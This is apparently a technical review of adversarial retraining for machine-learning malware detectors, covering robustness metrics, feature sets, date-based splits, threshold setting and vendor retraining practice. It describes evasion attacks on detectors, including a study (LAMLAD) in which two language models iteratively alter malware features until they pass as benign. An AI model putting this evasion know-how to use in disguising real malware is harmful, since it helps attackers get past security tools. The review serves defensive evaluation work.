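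| Detector | Hits | False alarms | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 860 | 138 | 86% | 1.5% | 86.1% |
| B | 770 | 19 | 77% | 0.2% | 86.1% |
| C | 860 | 509 | 86% | 5.7% | 72.6% |
| D | 649 | 138 | 65% | 1.5% | 72.6% |

Bostani and colleagues' linear model had an F1 of 86.1% before adversarial training and 72.6% after the harshest version of that training. These scores alone don't show whether the training multiplied the false alarms, as in going from A to C, or made the detector miss more malware, as in going from A to D.

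For performance under attack they use relative robustness. Let R be the percentage of altered malicious apps that a detector still flags. Then

relative robustness = (R after training − R before) ÷ (100 − R before) × 100.

The top of the fraction is the improvement, and the bottom is the largest possible improvement. Suppose training raises R from 10% to 55% for one detector and from 60% to 82% for another. The first gains 45 of a possible 90 points, so its relative robustness is 50%. The second gains only 22 points, but out of a possible 40, so its relative robustness is 55%.

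By the same formula, the MalConv results of Lucas and colleagues give a relative robustness of 84% for displacement training against displacement attacks and 62% for rewriting training against rewriting attacks. Attack success fell by 76 percentage points in the first case and only 16 in the second. The difference in points makes rewriting training look much weaker than it was, because rewriting attacks had succeeded only 26% of the time before training.

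Relative robustness doesn't show how many attacks still get through, which in the invented example is 45% for the first detector and 18% for the second. It also exaggerates small changes when the untreated detector is already good. For example, a fall from 98% to 97% gives a relative robustness of −50%.

### Why a linear model gives way

The table shows F1 scores on DREBIN20 before and after adversarial training that altered half of the malware. The budget is the number of features the attack could change. It varies because the researchers chose the value at which the realistic attacks succeeded most often.

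| Features | Model | Budget | Before | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Deep network | 50 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Sparse | Linear SVM | 100 | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Sparse | Decision tree | 70 | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Dense | Deep network | 90 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Dense | Linear SVM | 25 | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
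| Dense | Decision tree | 75 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

On sparse features, PGD training lowered the linear model's score by 13.5 points and raised the deep network's by 0.8. The linear model's budget, which was twice as large, is not the main reason for this difference. The deep network still scored 88.9% with a budget of 80, and the linear model fell to 76.2% with a budget of only 65.

An invented example shows why a linear model has so little room. Consider four apps:

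| App | Features |
|---|---|
| Malware that steals bank codes | reads texts, sends texts |
| Malware that eavesdrops | records sound, uploads files |
| Benign backup app | reads texts, uploads files, has a settings screen |
| Benign voice messenger | sends texts, records sound, has a settings screen |

A linear detector can separate the malicious apps from the benign ones by adding one point for each of the four behaviours, subtracting one for a settings screen and flagging any total above 1.5. Both malicious apps score 2, and both benign apps score 1. An attacker then adds a settings screen to each malicious app, and the detector no longer flags them.

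Retraining can't fix this detector. The two altered malicious apps together have each behaviour once and two settings screens, and so do the two benign apps. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, whatever the weights are. If both malicious apps score above the threshold, at least one benign app must too.

A neural network can learn that reading texts matters when the app also sends them, and that recording sound matters when the app also uploads files. It then flags both malicious apps, with or without the settings screen, and passes both benign ones. It still cannot tell apart a malicious and a benign app with identical features, as in the region example earlier.

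PK-Greedy training gave the linear model very little protection. The model kept an F1 of 85.1% on sparse features, largely because the training had barely changed it.

McFadden and colleagues found the same thing on newer apps, from 2021 to 2024. The table compares detectors trained on a learning agent's varied samples with detectors trained on a greedy attack's narrow set. It gives F1 in the first month of testing and the success rate of new attacks by the learning agent, averaged over ten runs. Almost all attacks by such agents succeeded against detectors without adversarial training.

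| Classifier | F1 before | F1, varied samples | Attack success | F1, narrow samples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7% | 73.7% | 9.8% | 80.7% | 99.9% |
| SecSVM | 78.7% | 60.8% | 8.9% | 68.3% | 48.4% |
| Random forest | 83.3% | 81.8% | 1.9% | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4% | 80.1% | 7.2% | 81.3% | 12.1% |
| DRMD | 76.8% | 65.9% | 7.6% | 71.3% | 86.4% |

The linear SVM lost eight F1 points when it was made to resist nine in ten attacks, and it had no defence against the attacks when its F1 score was maintained. SecSVM, a linear model designed to be harder to evade, lost almost 18 points. DeepDrebin, a deep network, became robust with no loss of F1.

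However, a flexible model doesn't guarantee a small loss. DRMD, also a neural network but trained by reinforcement learning, lost 11 points, while two other networks lost about one point each. With varied samples, the random forest lost only 1.5 points and attack success fell to 1.9%, so a defender who prefers trees to neural networks can keep using them.

### Raising the share of modified samples

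Bostani and colleagues also varied the share of malware that the attack alters during training, from 10% to 100%, with the budget fixed at 50 features. With one malicious app in ten, altering half the malware changes about 5% of the training set, and altering all of it changes about 10%.

A larger share of modified samples generally made all three kinds of model more robust, but the effect on F1 score varied by model. On sparse features, PGD training eventually gave the linear model a relative robustness above 60%, though its F1 kept falling as the share rose. The deep network's F1 hardly changed. The decision tree's F1 fell a little on sparse features and more on dense ones.

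JSMA samples harmed the linear model less than PGD samples did, but also protected it less on sparse features. For deep networks, training on the milder JSMA samples often gave more protection. Across all three models on DREBIN20, JSMA training protected better than PGD training in 120 of 240 comparisons. These results give little support to the usual advice to train on the worst sample the attack can find.

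The budget had no such steady effect on the tree or the deep network. This may be partly because the attacker always had the same budget as the defender, so a higher budget made both the training and the test harder. In a separate test on sparse features, the researchers kept the attacker's budget low and raised the defender's from 100 to up to 800 features. This brought little or no benefit in most cases and made some models worse.

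Small changes to the budget could also have large effects. One decision tree flagged 58.1% of altered malware after training with a budget of 50, but only 18.8% with a budget of 55. Five extra features seem unlikely to explain the whole drop. Bostani and colleagues found that the same model trained twice with the same settings could get different F1 scores, so they fixed the random numbers used in training. This makes the results repeatable but doesn't show how much they would vary with other random numbers. Differences of a point or so in their tables, including the deep network's gain of 0.8, may be due to chance.

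The share of modified samples also interacts with the budget. Deep networks and trees trained with large budgets were sometimes poorly protected, and raising the share often helped the deep networks. A likely reason is that a larger budget allows many more altered versions of each app, so the model needs more samples to learn about them. A defender who raises only the budget may conclude too early that training on larger changes is useless.

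### Dense features and clear labels

Detectors that used dense features often gained more robustness. Bostani and colleagues trained 20 deep networks with JSMA at different budgets on DREBIN20. With dense features, 17 exceeded 50% relative robustness against PK-Greedy, compared with 12 with sparse features. The difference was larger for the linear model trained on EvadeDroid, which gained 31.7% robustness against PK-Greedy with dense features and 0.5% with sparse ones.

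The researchers' explanation is that training can cover more of a small feature space. Changing 50 features affects 13% of the dense set but only 0.5% of the sparse one. After a few thousand samples, most of the dense features an attacker might use have probably appeared in some altered app. Many of those in the sparse set have not, so their weights stay the same.

The attacker also has fewer useful pieces of code to insert when the detector uses RAMDA features. McFadden and colleagues started from a shared collection of benign code and kept the pieces that changed at least one feature, which left 1,739 for RAMDA and 3,143 for DREBIN. Detectors without adversarial training were still vulnerable. When the attacker could practise on a similar model, 92.5% of attacks succeeded against detectors with RAMDA features, compared with 98.8% for DREBIN features.

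Bostani and colleagues recommend dense features, but all three models had lower F1 scores with dense features than with sparse ones before any adversarial training. The gap was 6 points for the deep network and 15 for the linear model. On unmodified apps, the deep network with sparse features still scored higher after every kind of adversarial training than the dense version did before any. A small feature set discards detail, some of which helps separate malware from benign apps. For a vendor whose sparse model already works, switching to dense features could lower F1 more than adversarial training would.

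They also advise choosing data in which the two classes are clearly separated, because their detectors often did better on APIGraph than on DREBIN20, both with and without attacks. But APIGraph counts an app as malware only if 15 engines agree, which leaves out much of the malware that is hard to recognise. When McFadden and colleagues raised their own requirement from two engines to four, the share of 2022 malware that their classifiers missed fell from 63.8% to 46.9%. Strict labels may well make training cleaner, but they also make the test easier by leaving out less clear-cut malware that a vendor would still have to detect.

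### Protection against one attack and not another

Training on realistic samples produced the most uneven result in the study. With sparse features, the deep network trained on PK-Greedy's realistic samples gained 63.6% robustness against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. When trained on JSMA, whose samples needn't correspond to any working app, it gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

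To find out why, Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed during training and how often it changed in the test attack. Protection tended to be strong when the same features changed in both. They also checked whether robust detectors had smoother decision boundaries, meaning that small random changes seldom altered the verdict. Smoothness was not a reliable sign of robustness, because the decision tree's robustness collapsed between budgets of 50 and 55 while its smoothness barely changed.

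PK-Greedy targets the features that most affect the current model's predictions, so it may repeatedly choose the same few. EvadeDroid has no access to the model's internals, so its search is less targeted. With dense features, this helped the defender, since training on EvadeDroid protected the deep network and the decision tree well against both attacks.

Greedy search is probably not the whole explanation. In McFadden and colleagues' experiment, greedy training worked well for DeepDrebin, and only 12.1% of the learning agent's attacks succeeded. Both of their attacks drew on the same collection of code, whereas PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid make their changes in different ways. The 0.3% may therefore reflect a kind of change that was absent from the network's training. This would fit McFadden and colleagues' finding that protection collapsed when the attacker gained code that the defender had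 lacked.

The uneven results also suggest that an attacker with incomplete knowledge of the model can be more dangerous than one who knows everything about it, contrary to a common assumption in testing. Deep networks trained with PGD mostly resisted PK-Greedy better than they resisted EvadeDroid, although only PK-Greedy used full knowledge of the model. Bostani and colleagues recommend testing against both kinds of attacker.

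Realistic samples also took far longer to generate. PGD and JSMA needed between 0.002 and 0.09 seconds per sample, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid needed more than 200 seconds. The researchers cut this to about one second by searching on lists of features, the same shortcut McFadden and colleagues used. Even then, training the deep network with PK-Greedy could take about 15 hours per pass through the data. They therefore tried training on realistic samples only with the smaller collection, DREBIN20, and nobody knows whether the lopsided result would recur on APIGraph.

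### Why studies disagree about adding more

Bostani and colleagues say their results on the share of modified samples challenge two earlier studies that found little benefit in adding more of them, but the three experiments increased different things.

| Study | What increased | Model and input | Modified samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Samples, from 1,500 to 6,000 | Random forest, features of Windows programs | Feature space | No gain |
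| Lucas and colleagues | Batches, from 10,000 to 55,000 | Neural network, raw bytes | Working programs | Displacement success fell from 21% to 14% |
| Bostani and colleagues | Share of malware altered, from 10% to 100% | Three models, Android features | Feature space | More robust, with a loss of F1 in linear models |

Lucas and colleagues varied only the length of training and kept the share of modified samples at one half. That is far higher than in the Android study, where even altering all the malware changes only about a tenth of the training apps. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit is already reached at low shares, but this is a guess because the studies differ in many other ways.

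The Android study disagrees more directly with Dyrmishi and colleagues, since both studies used feature-space samples and tested them against realistic attacks. The most likely cause is a difference in the samples. Dyrmishi and colleagues' PGD samples may have changed too little to affect a random forest, while every change in the Android study switched a feature on or off, which could affect any of the three models.

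Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded from their failures that if a small number of unrealistic samples brings no improvement, a larger number won't either. Their text classifiers support this rule. Training on misspelled sentences for 20 passes never gave as much protection as training on synonyms for 5. The Android results are consistent with the rule, because the feature-space samples there already changed features that the realistic attacks used. A defender can apply the rule by training on a small batch and testing the classifier against a realistic attack before generating a large batch.

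### Choosing a starting point

The recommendations of Bostani and colleagues depend on the model and the features together.

| Detector | Samples to start with | Share of modified samples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, any features | Realizable, or with small or low-confidence changes | Small, and never all the malware |
| Shallow tree, sparse features | Feature space | Small, with a check on clean performance at each increase |
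| Deep network, sparse features | Feature space | Small at first, then larger |
| Deep network, dense features | Realizable | Small at first, then larger |

The advice in the first row is the weakest, because the mild settings that preserve a linear model's performance tend to leave it open to attack. Replacing a linear detector with a random forest or a deep network would probably work better than searching for the right share of modified samples. If the linear model has to stay, for instance because analysts need to read its weights, the McFadden figures suggest that real protection would lower F1 by about eight points.

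The advice for deep networks with sparse features rests largely on the comparison between JSMA and PK-Greedy. Training such a network on realizable samples gave McFadden and colleagues strong protection with no loss of F1 once the samples were varied. A defender who can already generate varied realizable samples has no reason to switch to unrealistic feature-space samples. A defender who can't may start with them and compare the features they change with those a realistic attack changes. If the two lists hardly overlap, training with a different attack is likely to help more than increasing the share of modified samples.

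All of this evidence comes from Android, mostly from yes/no features that an attacker can switch on by adding code, whereas many Windows detectors use counts and sizes, or raw bytes. Neither study tested boosted trees such as LightGBM. The most similar model they tested was a random forest, and its good result is encouraging, but a vendor would have to repeat the comparison on its own model.

The repeat should also replace F1 with the measure the product depends on. *DeepTrust* (2025), for example, describes an Android robustness competition that disqualifies any detector that flags more than 1% of a benign-only test set. The organisers then measure how much malware each remaining detector catches with 0, 25, 50 and 100 altered features, and the result at 100 decides the winner. This rule would disqualify the invented detectors A and C, which have false positive rates of 1.5% and 5.7%, but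 not B, even though B has the same F1 as A.

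## Testing a retrained detector and deciding when to stop

A vendor can test a retrained detector in six steps:

1. Sort the files by date, and train only on files older than the test files.
2. Keep each source file and all its altered versions on the same side of the split.
3. Set a new threshold for each model, using benign files that appear in neither the training nor the final test.
4. Measure the TPR and the actual FPR on newer files, with separate counts for different kinds of benign software.
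5. Attack the retrained model afresh, and count a success only if the altered file scores below the new threshold.
6. Attack it again with methods that supplied no training samples.

The order matters because a mistake in the split affects every later figure, and a badly set threshold distorts both the TPR and the attack success rate.

### Splitting by date

A random split lets a detector train on malware that is newer than some of its test files, which a deployed detector can't do. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. In cross-validation, which mixed all the years, a linear detector had an F1 of 0.85 and a deep network 0.84. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on the following four years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36.

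A vendor who retrains a detector every few weeks should expect a much smaller drop than one who leaves it unchanged for four years. The test period should be about as long as the detector will be used before it is next retrained.

Kan and colleagues also require malicious and benign files from the same months. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by functions that Android introduced later. The test set needs a realistic share of malware too, because precision and F1 depend on that share, although TPR and FPR don't. For a linear detector trained mostly on malware, increasing the malicious share of the test set from 10% to 90% raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.80.

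Each altered file also needs a date, which should be its source file's date, regardless of when the defender made the altered version. If an attack inserts pieces of benign software into the training samples, those pieces should also predate the test period.

### Keeping versions of a file together

An attack can turn one malicious file into hundreds of versions that still share most of their bytes. Suppose a defender makes 50 versions of each of 200 files and puts a random 80% of the versions in the training set. For each version in the test set, the training set then contains about 40 other versions of the same file. The detector can pass the test by memorising, for each of the 200 files, some function that the attack never changes, without learning anything that helps it detect other files.

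Lucas and colleagues give this risk as one reason for altering so many different programs. They prepared 126,009, whereas earlier work on the same attacks had used 200. They did not measure how much a detector trained on a small pool would memorise.

A related problem arises when the collected files are already near-copies of each other. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) examined ten data sets that represent programs as images. In one, 50.6% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set. Removing files with identical hashes did not solve the problem, because two different files can produce the same image.

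When the researchers kept near-copies together and retrained, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven data sets. Most of these classifiers sort malware into families, so the drop for a detector could be quite different. The drop also depends on the form of the model's input. For one collection, accuracy fell by about ten points when the model used images of the programs. Feature lists of the same programs contained few near-copies, and accuracy with them did not fall. A defender should therefore look for near-copies in the form the model receives.

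Splitting by date doesn't remove such copies, since an app released this month may be almost identical to one from last year. Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies from their data set, but only within each week, so a training file and a test file from different weeks can still be near-copies. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, found many test apps with the same representation as an older training app. In one of their two case studies, a random forest beat a graph neural network on the full test set, but the network did better once these apps were removed.

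Liu and colleagues drop the newer copies from the test set. Moving the older copies into it would break the date order. They argue that a signature can catch malware the vendor already knows, so the model's value depends on how it handles the rest. A deployed detector does receive copies, though, so it makes sense to report results both with and without them. For altered files, a record of the source is safer than a similarity search, because a large alteration can hide the relationship.

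### Setting the threshold again

Retraining shifts the scores of benign files, so the old threshold no longer gives the old FPR. In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) criticise the common practice of choosing the threshold that gives the desired FPR on the test set. A vendor can't choose a threshold this way for future files. They found that this practice can misstate the TPR by more than 30% of its value.

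Even a properly chosen threshold can miss its target FPR. Nguyen and colleagues wanted an FPR of at most 0.1% and aimed for 0.09% to leave a margin. On 2.8 million benign test files, a neural network stayed within the limit at 0.097%, but a LightGBM model reached 0.149%. That is about 4,230 false alarms where the limit allowed 2,830, and the difference is far too large to be chance. The test files must have differed from the files used to set the threshold, so a larger sample of the same older files would not have helped. Recent benign files are better for setting the threshold, and the vendor should report the actual FPR beside the target.

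Attack success also has to refer to the new threshold, since an altered file that the old one would have caught may now pass.

### How many benign files the test needs

At an FPR of 0.1%, a test on 10,000 benign files should produce about ten false alarms, but the count could easily be five or eighteen by chance. The table gives the 95% range for the true FPR when a test produces exactly the expected number of false alarms.

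| Benign files | False alarms at 0.1% | Range for the true FPR | False alarms at 0.01% | Range for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05–0.18% | 1 | 0–0.06% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08–0.12% | 10 | 0.005–0.018% |
| 303,000 | 303 | 0.09–0.11% | 30 | 0.007–0.014% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.09–0.11% | 100 | 0.008–0.012% |

Nguyen and colleagues regard an estimate of the false positive rate as unreliable if the test set is too small to produce about 100 false positives. By that rule, a vendor needs 100,000 benign files to measure a rate of 0.1% and a million to measure 0.01%. The vendor should use about as many files to set the threshold, because an error in the threshold carries over into the test. The data set of Joyce and colleagues has 303,000 benign test files, enough to measure 0.1% but not 0.01%.

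Lucas and colleagues set each threshold using 13,926 benign test files, so each one depended on about 14 false positives. The true FPR at that threshold could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%. They tested all their models on the same benign files, which makes comparisons between models more reliable than the individual rates, but a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in TPR means little.

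These ranges assume unrelated files. A thousand builds of the same installer add little more information than one.

Comparing two detectors takes fewer files if both scan the same ones, because only the changed verdicts matter. Suppose retraining adds 30 false alarms and removes 10, raising the total from 100 to 120. If the two totals came from separate samples, they could easily differ by chance, but if both detectors scanned the same files, the 30-to-10 split almost certainly reflects a real increase.

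### Benign files that the average hides

A detector can meet its overall FPR target and still be unusable. If 100,000 benign test files include 50 core Windows files, the detector could flag all 50, plus 50 others, and have an FPR of 0.1%.

In *Shallow Security*, Oliveira, Grégio and colleagues (2019) ran three detectors on the files of a fresh Windows installation. All three had been trained on the same public data set of 1.1 million programs, without adversarial training.

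| Detector | FPR on Windows programs | FPR on Windows libraries |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 71.21% | 56.40% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 87.72% | 80.55% |
| LightGBM | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The FPR in the first row is far higher than an ordinary test would suggest. Nguyen and colleagues trained their own MalConv on the same data set, and it classified 90.9% of the test files correctly. Half of those files were benign, so its FPR was at most about 18%. The two versions of MalConv may differ in training and threshold, but that hardly explains such a wide gap.

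Non-negative MalConv uses only evidence of malice, which makes it harder to fool by adding benign material. It also performed worst of the three on clean Windows files, so a defender who chose between the two MalConv models by their resistance to added data would have picked the one with more false alarms.

Despite its zeros, LightGBM also failed on some benign files. When Oliveira and colleagues compressed benign programs with UPX, a common packing tool, the feature-based detector treated UPX itself as a sign of malware. Each detector failed on a different kind of benign file, and a single FPR would not have shown either failure.

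The benign test set needs separate groups for operating-system files, installers, packed software, drivers and whatever else customers depend on. Benign files that share features with the altered malware also need their own group, since retraining is most likely to raise their scores. Another useful group is benign programs altered with the same tool as the malware. If the detector flags many of them, it has probably learned to recognise the tool.

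Small groups of files can't support a precise false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the test set of Joyce and colleagues would yield about six false alarms among its 6,000 benign PDFs and three among its 3,000 benign Linux programs. For core system files, one false alarm should be enough to stop a release, whatever the rate. A staged release, which begins with a small share of customers, may reveal kinds of software that the vendor forgot to test.

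### Attacking the retrained model

Testing a retrained detector on the altered files it was trained on only shows whether it has memorized them. Testers have to generate new attacks from new source files and, if the attacker is assumed to know the model, target the retrained version.

A defender needs to attack nearly 1,200 different source files to measure an attack success rate of 14% to within two percentage points. The result also applies only to files that the attack can handle. Lucas and colleagues could alter 8,576 of the 13,906 malicious files in their test partition, because the attacks needed unpacked programs that a disassembler could read and that the original model detected with high confidence.

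A December 2025 study shows how much depends on the choice of attack. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) presents LAMLAD, which uses two language models to alter the feature list of a malicious app. One model adds a feature, and the other judges whether the app looks malicious and explains why. They repeat this until the second model judges the app benign, and only then is the result tested on the real detector. Either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash could fill each role, which gave four pairings.

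The researchers took 50 adversarial examples from each of four pairings, added all 200 to the training set and retrained three detectors. They then tested the detectors against the same pairings.

| Detector | Average attack success before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 94% | 63% |
| Neural network | 95% | 62% |
| Boosted trees | 93% | 45–53% |

The reported reduction of more than 30% is in percentage points, which is a large effect for 200 samples that made up just over 1% of the training malware. The detectors evidently learned something that carried over to other samples from the same generators.

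Lan and Nait-Abdesselam had already run two other attacks, HIV and EvadeDroid, which succeeded 80–93% of the time against the original detectors. They don't report repeating these attacks after retraining, so it is unclear whether the protection extends to them. They also don't report the TPR or FPR of the retrained detectors. Before retraining, the FPR was between 2.1% and 3.4%. If it rose afterwards, some of the drop in attack success may have come from the detectors flagging more apps in general.

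The split raises a further doubt because LAMLAD altered malware from the test set, and the study does not mention removing the 200 source apps before the second test. If that test covered all of the roughly 4,000 malicious apps in the set, the source apps could account for at most about five percentage points of the reduction. Their close relatives could account for more, since the collection has roughly 100 apps from each of 196 families and the study describes no split by date or family.

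Testing against the same generator is still worthwhile because it can show that the protection is weak. The SVM and the neural network let through more than 60% of attacks from the generators that supplied their training samples. A good result would only justify going on to other attacks. A better design would leave one generator out of training and test on samples it makes from source files not used in training. The deep network gained 63.6% relative robustness against one attack but 0.3% against another, so testing on the omitted generator can change the verdict.

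### When retraining pays

Suppose a share *q* of malware uses the attack and the rest arrives unaltered. The share of all malware that a detector catches is then roughly

(1 − *q*) × TPR + *q* × (1 − attack success).

The table applies this to the MalConv detectors trained on displaced code.

| Share of malware using the attack | Original | After 10,000 batches | After 55,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
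| 0% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 94.8% |
| 1% | 95.2% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| 2% | 94.4% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| 5% | 91.8% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 88.7% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 78.9% | 87.6% | 93.0% |

If *L* is the loss in clean TPR and *G* the fall in attack success, both in percentage points, retraining pays when *q* is above

*L* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

This gives the earlier break-even shares of about 8% after 10,000 batches and about 2% after 55,000, where *L* is 1.3 and *G* is 76. The longer-trained detector also catches more malware at every value of *q*, so the only reason to stop at 10,000 would be to save computation.

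The break-even share is much more sensitive to the clean TPR than to attack success. With about 13,900 malicious test files, sampling error could put *L* between roughly 0.8 and 1.8 points, which gives a break-even share between 1.0% and 2.3%. An error of seven points in *G* changes the share by less than 0.2 points. So a defender with limited time should measure the clean TPR precisely before attacking thousands more files.

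The formula is rough. It treats every altered file as one the detector would have caught in its original form. Multiplying the last term by the TPR corrects for that and raises the two break-even shares only to about 9% and 1.8%. The formula also assumes that every attacker knows the model completely and gets a single try, and that all malware is equally harmful.

The hardest quantity to estimate is *q*, because the vendor doesn't see the files that got through. Investigations of actual intrusions help, as do files that the detector first passed but other evidence later showed to be malicious. Attackers may also change methods once the retrained detector is in use, which lowers *q* for the old attack and raises it for another. Working through a range of values is therefore safer than relying on one. If the plausible range is 5–10%, the detector trained for 55,000 batches is clearly worthwhile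 throughout it.

### Adding the cost of false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that both detectors have the same FPR. If the retrained one has a higher FPR in practice, the break-even share becomes

(*L* + *c* × *r* × *F*) ÷ (*L* + *G*).

Here *F* is the rise in the FPR in percentage points, *r* is the number of benign files for each malicious one, and *c* is the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the cost of a missed malicious file. The table uses the detector trained for 55,000 batches and the earlier example of a million benign files and 1,000 malicious files a day.

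| Actual FPR | Extra false alarms a day | Break-even if 100 false alarms cost as much as one miss | Break-even if 10 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.11% | 100 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.15% | 500 | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| 0.20% | 1,000 | 3.0% | 14.6% |

An overrun like the LightGBM model's, from 0.1% to about 0.15%, may matter little or may raise the number of attacks needed to justify retraining nearly fivefold, depending on *c*, which the vendor has to choose.

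Nguyen and colleagues suggest a score with a much harsher penalty. They divide the amount by which the FPR exceeds its target by the target itself, then subtract the result from the TPR, so an FPR of 0.15% instead of 0.1% lowers the score by 50 percentage points. With 1,000 benign files for each malicious one, this treats one false alarm as equal to one missed malicious file. That seems too strict for an obscure utility and far too lenient for a system file that every customer has. A vendor can set a separate penalty for each group of benign files and add up the results, but should still reject any detector that flags a core system file.

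### Signs that it is time to stop or change the samples

The defender should make these decisions on a validation set and keep the final test set for the chosen model. Picking the best of many retrained models by their test results makes the selected model look better than it is.

Another round is worth running if it improves expected detection over the plausible range of *q* by more than the difference between two training runs that differ only in random seed. Attack success levelling off is not enough reason to stop, because the clean TPR may still be recovering, as it was for MalConv after 10,000 batches.

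| What the tests find | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success and clean TPR have both been flat for several rounds | The current samples have little left to teach | Stop |
| The search finds few new adversarial examples | The detector is stronger, or the search is too weak | Search longer, or train a new attacking agent, before stopping |
| Old altered files fail to evade, but new source files succeed | The detector has memorised parts of the sources | Use more source files, not more versions |
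| Attack success falls for the training attack only | The samples cover too few kinds of change | Add a different attack |
| The threshold keeps rising and clean TPR keeps falling | Benign files are getting higher scores | Reduce the perturbation budget or the share of modified samples, and add similar benign files |
| New false alarms cluster in one kind of software | The features may not separate it from altered malware | Stop adding those samples, and look for other features |
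| The break-even share is above any plausible *q* | Retraining costs more detections than it gains | Keep the earlier detector |

A rising threshold needs the quickest response, because training on more samples of the same kind can ruin the detector, as training on the largest appended-byte changes did to MalConv.

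## How security vendors retrain and release detectors

Testing is one stage of a cycle that a vendor repeats for as long as it sells the detector. The vendor collects files, labels them, adds modified samples, retrains and tests the model, exempts known benign files, releases the new version in stages and handles the false positives that customers report. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) describes a model's first training at the security company FireEye as only the start of the work, because threats keep changing and models must change with them.

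Vendors say little publicly about how they retrain and release detectors. Their accounts usually explain a problem or outline a method, but omit the share of modified samples in the training data and the false positive rate before and after retraining. Most of the figures in this section therefore come from researchers who imitated one stage of the cycle on their own data.

False-alarm counts from independent tests can't show what adversarial retraining did to a product's file classifier. Laboratories such as AV-TEST rate finished products, in which an allowlist or a cloud check can correct the classifier's mistake before the user sees it.

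### Collecting files

Vendors get files from their customers' machines and from services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file. The malware found in these sources can differ greatly. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) covers 405 malware samples linked to AI, gathered by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. Some just used the name of an AI brand, some contained code written by a language model, and some let a model direct the program's actions. Only 12 had appeared on machines protected by the company's endpoint product. About 97% had been found only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated environments where analysts run suspicious files.

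The count covers one vendor's customers and leaves out malware that nobody recognised as AI-linked. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in saying that its products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. Even so, the count shows how estimates of *q*, the share of malware that uses a given attack, can go wrong. McBroom found that most of the collection was proof-of-concept code, security tests and researchers' submissions. A vendor that estimated *q* from a public repository would count those uploads as attacks and train on too many modified samples.

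### Labelling altered malware

BlackBerry's *strategies for sanity checking machine learning models* (2019) describes labelling as one of the biggest bottlenecks in building a classifier, because it is difficult, slow and expensive. Modified samples that the vendor makes itself are easy to label, since each one takes the label of its source file. Altered malware among the files the vendor receives each day is riskier, because if another classifier assigns the labels, the changes that fool the detector may fool that classifier too. The file could then enter the training set as benign.

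Košťál and Jureček simulated this in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They ran five attack tools on two collections of Windows malware, one sorted by family and the other by type, and kept at most one altered version of each file. This left 44,347 altered files in the family collection and 33,596 in the type collection. They didn't run the altered files to check that they still worked.

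For each collection, they trained LightGBM detectors on data in which altered malware made up between 0.1% and 20% of the files. They varied the share of altered malware labelled benign from none to all, as if those files had fooled the classifier assigning the labels. They then measured how many other altered files each detector classified as benign.

In the family collection, a detector trained without altered files let through 26.1% of them. That share rose to 92.8% when altered files, all mislabeled, made up 0.5% of the training data. The F1 score on unaltered files was 0.9960 in both cases, so testing only on unaltered files would not have revealed the problem.

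Retraining on the same kind of file with correct labels made the detector harder to evade. The share of altered files that escaped detection fell below 26.1% for nearly every proportion of altered files the researchers tried in the training data, and F1 stayed at about 0.996. Retraining still helped when one in ten altered files was mislabelled, but when one in five was mislabelled, the detector did worse than with no altered files in training.

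Wrong labels did less harm in the type collection. Its original detector passed 72.9% of altered files, and retraining still lowered that share when a fifth of the altered files had the wrong label.

A few wrong labels probably do so much damage because the altered files share material that the attack tools insert, and few other training files contain it. The mislabelled files then largely determine what the model learns about that material. But the jump to 92.8% may be smaller on a vendor's data, because the family collection covers only 17 families and the detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection.

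A vendor can check for this problem before retraining by altering malware it has already identified, running the altered files through its normal labelling system and counting how many are labelled benign. If close to one in five are, the labelling needs fixing before altered files from outside go into the training set.

### What ReversingLabs says it did

ReversingLabs, which sells file-analysis products, has published an unusually specific account of adding modified samples to its training data. Its detector for Windows programs relies mainly on indicators, which are readable descriptions of a file's behaviour, and other hand-made features. The company studied changes to indicators that appear only in benign files and to features that record whether a file's headers, which describe its layout, follow the rules of the format.

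Adding benign indicators pushed the model's predictions towards benign, which could make the detector miss malware. Changing the header features pushed predictions towards malicious, because mostly malware triggers the header checks, and this could make the detector flag benign software.

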